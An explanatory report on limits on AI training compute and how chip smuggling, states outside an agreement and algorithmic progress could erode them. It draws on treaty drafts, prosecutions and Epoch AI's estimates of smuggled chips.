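# Chip smuggling, states outside the rules and algorithmic progress as threats to limits on AI compute

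## What a compute cap is and what can erode it

A compute cap is a rule that limits how much computation may go into training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its advocates want to limit the use of the specialised chips on which developers train AI, so that no one builds AI that people cannot control. Some versions forbid training runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations. Others forbid chip clusters above a set size outside monitored sites, and several proposals combine the two. As of early October 2026 no international cap is in force, though researchers have drafted several.

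A cap works only if the authorities know where the chips are and the permitted amount of computation stays too small to produce the capability the cap is meant to prevent. Smugglers make it harder to know where the chips are, as do states that stay outside the agreement or cheat on it. Researchers who find better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach that capability, usually without meaning to undermine the cap. Most of the hard evidence on evasion comes from American export controls on AI chips, which use similar mechanisms to a cap but have a different purpose.

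### Training compute and its units

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large set of numerical parameters that a computer adjusts step by step until the network does well on its training data. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, such as multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on ten trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives similar training compute for two openly released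 2025 models, roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

FLOP per second is easy to confuse with total FLOP, but it is a different quantity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses total FLOP as a proxy for what a trained model may be able to do, and FLOP per second as a measure of what a cluster of chips could train.

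AI hardware is usually measured against the H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. It performs about 2 × 10^15 dense 8-bit FLOP per second. "8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in 8 bits, and "dense" means that the figure excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same 8-bit speed as one H100. Scher and colleagues instead define the unit by 16-bit speed, at 989 trillion FLOP per second, half the 8-bit figure. Both definitions give the same count for chips that run twice as fast when the precision halves, but chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic count for less under the 8-bit definition.

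Chips in a training run are idle part of the time while they wait for data or for one another. At 50 per cent use, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, an H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip delivers about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Sixteen chips deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

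### Why advocates want to control chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before its developers have trained it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal failures that the testers have not thought of. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, and regulators can act on the estimate. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, performance corresponds to training compute "with occasional surprising leaps", and those leaps should worry anyone who relies on a fixed compute limit.

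The other argument is practical. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly, none of which is true of hardware. AI chips are also expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and frontier training takes thousands of them, in buildings with conspicuous power supplies and cooling. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide. They are much less sure about a site with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

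New chips are easier to count than old ones because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and no other firm matches TSMC's scale or yield in the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

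China, however, has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already makes some notable AI chips. The concentration of production also does nothing to control chips that firms have already sold. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that these older chips will still matter when newer, faster ones provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster can train the same model whatever its share of the world's computing power.

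### Caps, reporting thresholds and export controls

Laws already refer to training compute without capping it. The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk, a category that includes systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A developer who crosses that threshold takes on legal duties but may continue training, whereas a cap would prohibit crossing it.

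Better methods are therefore a more serious problem for a cap than for the European threshold. When they let developers build a powerful model with less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold does not cover a model that it should, but the European Commission can amend the figure without a full vote of Parliament. Amending a cap is too late if developers have already built the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

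Export controls restrict who may receive certain chips and chipmaking machines. American controls don't limit how much computing power American companies may use for training. They are meant to secure a relative lead, so the United States gains if China's computing power grows more slowly than its own, even while both grow. A cap sets an absolute limit for everyone, including the countries that enforce it.

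This difference affects how well evidence about export controls applies to a cap. A few thousand smuggled chips hardly change the balance between two countries that each own hundreds of thousands or millions, so an export-control official may tolerate a leak that would ruin a strict cap. Algorithmic progress is a serious problem for any fixed ceiling, but not especially for a country that wants to stay ahead, provided its own researchers benefit at least as much as their rivals. A shared cap might be easier to police in one respect, because both governments would have promised to look for hidden chips at home, whereas Chinese authorities have little reason to help enforce American export controls against Chinese buyers.

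### Four proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that four specify thresholds. The four are the papers by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's essay. The figures below for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay come from that comparison. The last column uses the earlier conversion, in which an H100 at half utilization delivers about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days.

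| Proposal | Training banned above | Cluster speed banned above | Monitoring or licence required above | H100s that reach the training ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | none | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | about 120,000 |
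| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second | about 120,000 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues overstates how strict their limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the earlier paper, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, gives that number as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny. The proposals also differ in what they count. Scher and colleagues count the computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also counts data preparation, including the work of other AI models that produced the training data. The same run therefore comes out larger by his method, which makes his ceiling somewhat tighter than the figure suggests.

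The highest ban, at 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP, and the gap reflects a dilemma. Breaking the higher ban within 100 days takes about 120,000 H100s, and a site that large is hard to hide. But the higher ban permits everything below it, including whatever better algorithms will make possible there. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, better algorithms would make up a thousandfold difference in compute in a little over six years. The lower ban leaves far more room for such progress, but 120 H100s can break it, and those cost about $4 million at 2025 prices.

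Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. It is below the training compute of good models from 2025, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models that exceed it. They reason that nobody knows at what scale danger begins and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also call their numbers guesses that need further study.

Limiting a cluster's speed as well as total FLOP gives inspectors more time to notice a run that is heading over the total limit. Miotti and colleagues would cap speed at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^20, which correspond to 5,000 and 50,000 H100s if the drafters mean 8-bit arithmetic. At half use, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives inspectors ample time. Under Aguirre's cap, the same run would take less than eight months.

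Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote their proposal as a treaty, with articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work, and in an emergency the director-general could change the thresholds for thirty days without waiting for the Council. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit their code and data beforehand. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developers could use only training techniques from an approved list.

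Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of chip locations, types and quantities, updated at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation and check how operators use them. Parties would need authorisation to sell AI chips to anyone outside the treaty, and requests would be refused by default. Other articles would restrict research into more efficient training and better chips, provide for surprise inspections, and allow states to act against violators, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force against AI hardware.

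The draft has gaps in enforcement. A surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each power's intelligence services to make up for this. The 16-chip limit also suits the ban on training better than the ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 73 days to reach the 10^23 at which the post-training ban begins. The owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster could therefore break that ban, and the authorities would depend on informants or luck to find out.

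### The political position in late 2026

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Interest in slowing AI development has since grown, though mostly in forms other than the agreement they propose. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project followed in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that interprets pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears within a jurisdiction.

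None of the measures in that document caps FLOP. The simplest is a temporary pause in improving frontier models. Another would require companies to devote, for instance, 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. A third would let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The most ambitious would cap the risk that each company may run, as independent assessors estimate it. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance. Such rules could start sooner than a treaty, since everyone knows which American companies to audit. The rules would not reach a developer whose chips the auditors do not know about, and the AI Futures Project itself recommends moving from domestic to international pacing as early as feasible.

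Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Meanwhile, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping promoted an open-source AI network for developing economies under Chinese leadership. According to Hsiao, Amodei accepts that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be impossible to achieve.

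Washington nevertheless announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). An incident channel falls far short of a shared register of chips. Trump refuses a slowdown for the same reason that export controls exist, which is to stay ahead, and a government with that aim has little cause to accept a cap on its own compute.

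### From hidden chips to capability

How much a violator can achieve depends on a product of four factors:

**effective compute = uncontrolled chips × speed × time × algorithmic efficiency**

Speed means the useful FLOP per second that each chip delivers. Multiplying the first three factors gives the total FLOP used. Multiplying that total by algorithmic efficiency gives the FLOP that developers would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods in use when the cap was set. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and reaches 3 when developers can get the same result with a third of the compute.

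Suppose someone runs 1,000 hidden H100s at half utilisation for a year, using about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is thirty times the ban in the MIRI draft, three times the 10^25 FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 3 per cent of the ban that Miotti and Aguirre propose. If training methods are three times as efficient by then, the run achieves what would once have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The violator could have gained as much by obtaining another 2,000 chips or by staying hidden for three years instead of one.

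Smuggling raises the number of uncontrolled chips. So does a state that refuses to join, since inspectors cannot reach any of the chips on its territory, and it can run them for as long as it likes. Inspections mainly reduce the time factor. A cluster closed after three months has delivered a quarter of its yearly total. Chip designers raise the speed factor, so Scher and colleagues would restrict their work too. A more efficient chip also needs less electricity for the same computation, which makes the building that houses it easier to hide.

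Unlike the other three factors, algorithmic efficiency also multiplies the effect of lawful compute. A developer who stays just below the cap gets a more capable model every year from the same number of FLOP, so the limit can fail even if no one hides any chips. To hold the permitted capability steady, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve, and the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find would shrink at the same rate.

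Some violators will get less from the compute budget than this product suggests, because memory and the connections between chips also limit training, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. A thousand chips spread across fifty places are less useful for training than a thousand in one place, although recent work at Google DeepMind has cut the bandwidth that distributed training needs by a factor of about 100. Violators who start from an existing model will get more from the budget. Developers have already released the parameters of many large models, and anyone with a copy can use an entire hidden budget for post-training.

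## How restricted chips reach buyers, and how many have

Most of the evidence on uncontrolled AI chips concerns China, where buyers have probably obtained several hundred thousand chips that American law bars anyone from sending them without a licence. Prosecutors have described some of the routes in detail. The total is much less certain, because it depends mainly on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

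### Why a black market arose

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Designers such as Nvidia then sold Chinese buyers chips that fell just below the performance limits, so a year later officials tightened the limits to cover those chips. They also extended the controls to Middle Eastern countries and to companies abroad that are headquartered in China, as Head Topics recounts in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

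In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained why Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's restricted chips. The chips are faster and more plentiful than those that Chinese laboratories can buy legally, and their software is more mature. CNAS counted 22 notable models that developers had built exclusively in China by 2025 and for which the hardware was known. Only two were built using Chinese chips.

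Smugglers faced little risk. According to CNAS, earlier smuggling of American technology to China rarely led to penalties. The trade is not a crime inside China, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers there can advertise the chips openly. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Smugglers profit from the gap between the manufacturer's price and the price in China. Epoch AI suggests that the Chinese price may be 1.5 to 2 times as high, though the markup varies across its cases. One trader resold about 2,000 chips for $103 million that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. Another resold 4,800 chips for $230 million, a markup of only 28 per cent on $180 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases. By comparison, the Commerce Department's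 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had about $55 million a year to enforce them.

The price gap also depends on what buyers can get lawfully. After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which cut off that supply. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered.

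The H20 rule accounts for only part of the surge. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, were reaching the Chinese market in the same months, and the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after model. Some buyers would have paid smugglers for a B200 even if the H20 had still been on sale.

President Trump reopened a legal route in December 2025, when he allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25 per cent fee for the American government. A January 2026 rule then required officials to review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Even if Nvidia had passed the whole fee on to buyers, a legal H200 would have cost less than a smuggled one at 1.5 times the manufacturer's price. Smugglers should therefore have lost customers, at least among buyers who didn't insist on Blackwell chips.

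Few legal chips have reached China, however. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The records mark approved orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. A Commerce official told the committee in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have supplied more computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Until they are delivered, they do little to lower the black-market price.

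### What prosecutors describe

Typically, a company outside China, or a front company in the United States, orders the chips and lies about who will use them. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that a firm called Janford Realtor bought chips meant for China and had never completed a property deal. The goods usually pass through a third country. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Neither country required a licence at the time, and the diversion came later, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

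The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a Californian maker of AI servers. The Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which considers itself a victim.

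According to the prosecutors, brokers found customers in China, and Liaw and Chang then directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order the servers in its own name. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Supermicro sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents presented Company-1 as the end user.

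Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Most news reports repeat this figure, but it is the value of the orders, not of the servers diverted. Prosecutors valued the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China. They also allege, without giving a total, that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there.

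Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put holds on shipments and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas and the real machines had already gone to China. They allege that Sun and another broker prepared replicas again in December for Commerce Department inspectors.

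Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. No court has yet tested the dollar figures or the charges against Liaw and Chang. Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that investigators traced the servers through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

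Prosecutors in Texas won the first convictions for diverting AI chips, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that they bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina between October 2024 and May 2025, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own. The United States Attorney traced more than $50 million of its funding to companies and people with links to China, as KEDT reports in *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

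Two other men face charges in connected schemes. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that does not exist. An undercover agent watched the work in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Benlin Yuan allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

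More cases followed in 2026. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China. Tom's Hardware also reports that a technology company's chief executive was arrested in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers.

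The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is that chips are missing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, whereas Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count.

American authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List of companies that need a licence for American exports (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed says it obeys the export controls.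 Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated how many chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It counted only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad, usually legally. It made one estimate from chips that leave legitimate supply chains and another from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

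The estimate of diversion begins with a database of cases from court papers and investigative journalism. Epoch AI excluded attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many are faster than an H100. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly 90 per cent of the total.

The figure for Supermicro covers all $2.5 billion of orders. At the same ratio of dollars to chips, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically describe as diverted would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80 per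 cent.

After these reductions, Epoch AI adds an estimate for undetected chips. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found a median of 25 per cent of the diverted computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The median draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

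Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. A rough calculation by hand starts with the midpoints of the assumptions for Supermicro and Megaspeed and adds the smaller cases, which gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the 80 per cent accuracy rate reduces this to about 153,000. If a quarter of the real flow is detected, the total is about 610,000. The total would be about 1.5 million if 10 per cent were detected, and about 190,000 if 80 per cent were.

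The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, with everything else at its midpoint, covers nearly all of that range. This assumption matters most, and it rests on an analogy with tax and fraud. The true rate could be higher or lower than the analogy suggests. Large operations are probably easier to notice than small ones, so the share of chips detected could be higher than the share of smugglers detected. But tax offices can audit people at home, while BIS depends on access to warehouses in other countries.

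### The market inside China

Epoch AI made its second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and widened the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts.

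Sales per dealer are harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumed that a dealer usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban, it allowed for rates of up to 40,000 a year, because the *Financial Times* had reported that a dealer called Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and raised its estimate accordingly.

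Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each would move 120,000 chips a year. The assumed ranges also allow for 150 dealers selling 12,000 each, which would total 1.8 million, or 15 times as many. The simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged draws from the two simulations, weighting the diversion estimate more heavily because court papers give specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is so close to the higher of the two estimates because both simulations produce some very high values, and a single high draw pulls an average up.

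Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which may make the result look more precise than it is. An average is more reliable than either estimate only if their errors differ. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the servers on sale in mid-2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The lower limit of 290,000 deserves particular caution, because the diversion estimate alone goes as low as 180,000.

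In the median estimate, smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's, about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. At the upper limit, they would make up most of China's total.

### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large numbers directly from server makers or chip designers, and send some on to China. The stock that sellers claimed in online listings provided a rough check. It implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

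Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them.

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
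| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals differ from the sums of the two years' figures because these are medians, and the median of a total need not equal the sum of the yearly medians. Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher than CNAS's in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power, because it assumes faster chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both support a large share of Blackwells, so Epoch AI's figure for that share is probably better.

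The similar chip counts support each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate closely on CNAS's work. All three also rely on much of the same journalism. Together they make a total of only a few thousand chips very hard to believe, but they don't show whether the true figure is nearer to 300,000 or to a million.

### Would smuggled chips work well enough?

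Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, and once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. That weight would not prevent the kind of smuggling prosecutors describe. They allege that the Supermicro scheme moved servers as ordinary freight with the help of a logistics company.

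Nvidia's better argument is that smuggled hardware makes a poor data centre because the company does not support it. Large clusters need spare parts, software updates and technicians who can find faults, so a buyer without the manufacturer's help will probably lose some computing time.

Buyers have paid well above the manufacturer's price, in orders of up to thousands of chips, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines hardly worked. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so Chinese operators were evidently able to run Nvidia hardware at competitive prices. But some of those chips were surely legal, and the count of 22 Chinese models also doesn't separate smuggled Nvidia chips from lawful ones. In Hsu's case, prosecutors did not speculate about what the buyers did with the chips. The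 evidence that smugglers deliver chips is therefore much better than the evidence on how well the chips perform afterwards.

Nvidia's argument gives some reassurance about high limits on compute but almost none about low ones. If poor support cut the chips' useful output in half, a violator would need 240 H100s instead of 120 to break the MIRI draft's training ban in 100 days, which would be only a nuisance. The limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose take a thousand times as many chips to break. In a cluster that large, some part is nearly always failing, so the lack of support could become a serious handicap.

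### What would change under a cap

A cap on AI compute could raise or lower the demand for smuggled chips. Under the export controls, any Chinese company that wants more computing power than it can get legally is a possible customer, even if it only wants to run a chatbot. A cap with monitored data centres would let such a company do its work legally. Hidden chips would mainly attract people who wanted to train beyond the limit, and there should be far fewer of them. But they would have no legal substitute, such as a weaker chip or one rented abroad, so they might pay much more than twice the manufacturer's price. Ordinary companies in countries outside the agreement would also buy smuggled chips if members refused to sell to them, as the MIRI draft would have members do by default.

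If China joined, it would presumably outlaw the resale of unregistered chips. Dealers could no longer advertise on public marketplaces, so they would be harder to reach, both for buyers and for the journalists and researchers who have relied on them for half of Epoch AI's estimate. The trade might well shrink, but outsiders would know less about its size.

Smugglers should find it harder to get chips if inspectors track each one from the factory. Company-1 allegedly kept ordering servers over two years, and a register with regular physical checks could have exposed the missing machines much earlier. But inspectors could mistake replicas for real servers. Supermicro's auditors had a count of 2,107 servers, which was worthless if none of them worked. Tracking can also fail at the factory if the manufacturer does not know its real customer. CNAS notes that TSMC came under investigation for its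 role in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under American export restrictions.

Better tracking of new chips would do nothing about those that smugglers have already delivered. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the hardware smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 5,500 clusters of 120 H100s, each able to break the MIRI draft's training ban in 100 days. Even if Chinese owners declared 99 per cent of that hardware when a cap began, the undeclared 1 per cent would be enough for 55 such clusters.

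## Measures against chip smuggling

A chip is easiest to track while it is in the factory. Each later sale adds an owner, a warehouse or a border, and once smugglers have delivered the chip, someone has to search for it. Most proposed measures therefore aim to stop chips from going missing.

### Production

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced chips. They propose that governments register those plants, monitor them continuously and track each chip to its data centre. Parties to an agreement might also examine each other's chip designs and test finished chips, because a state could secretly weaken the tracking features during manufacture.

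Inspectors could check a foundry's figures against the records of memory makers and packaging plants, because a foundry that hid part of its output would also need undeclared high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The comparison would have a margin of error, since every plant discards some defective parts. An error of one per cent in a million chips would be 10,000 chips, enough for more than 80 clusters of 120 H100s.

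American rules already require foundries and packaging firms to check who designed a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for these firms in January 2025. Officials now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A firm can overcome this presumption in three ways, which depend on an approved or authorised designer or an approved packaging company (Federal Register, 2026).

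In November 2026 BIS closed two of those ways for designers based in China and some other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Foundries and packagers also need a licence to ship a data-centre chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This will hurt some honest firms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rules control who may order chips, but they don't give anyone a running count of what each plant makes.

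### Sale

Chip companies could find out much more about their customers, but American law gives them little reason to try. CNAS points out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can fine a company that did not know about a diversion, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company therefore runs less legal risk by asking few questions than by asking many and ignoring a worrying answer. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate clear warning signs.

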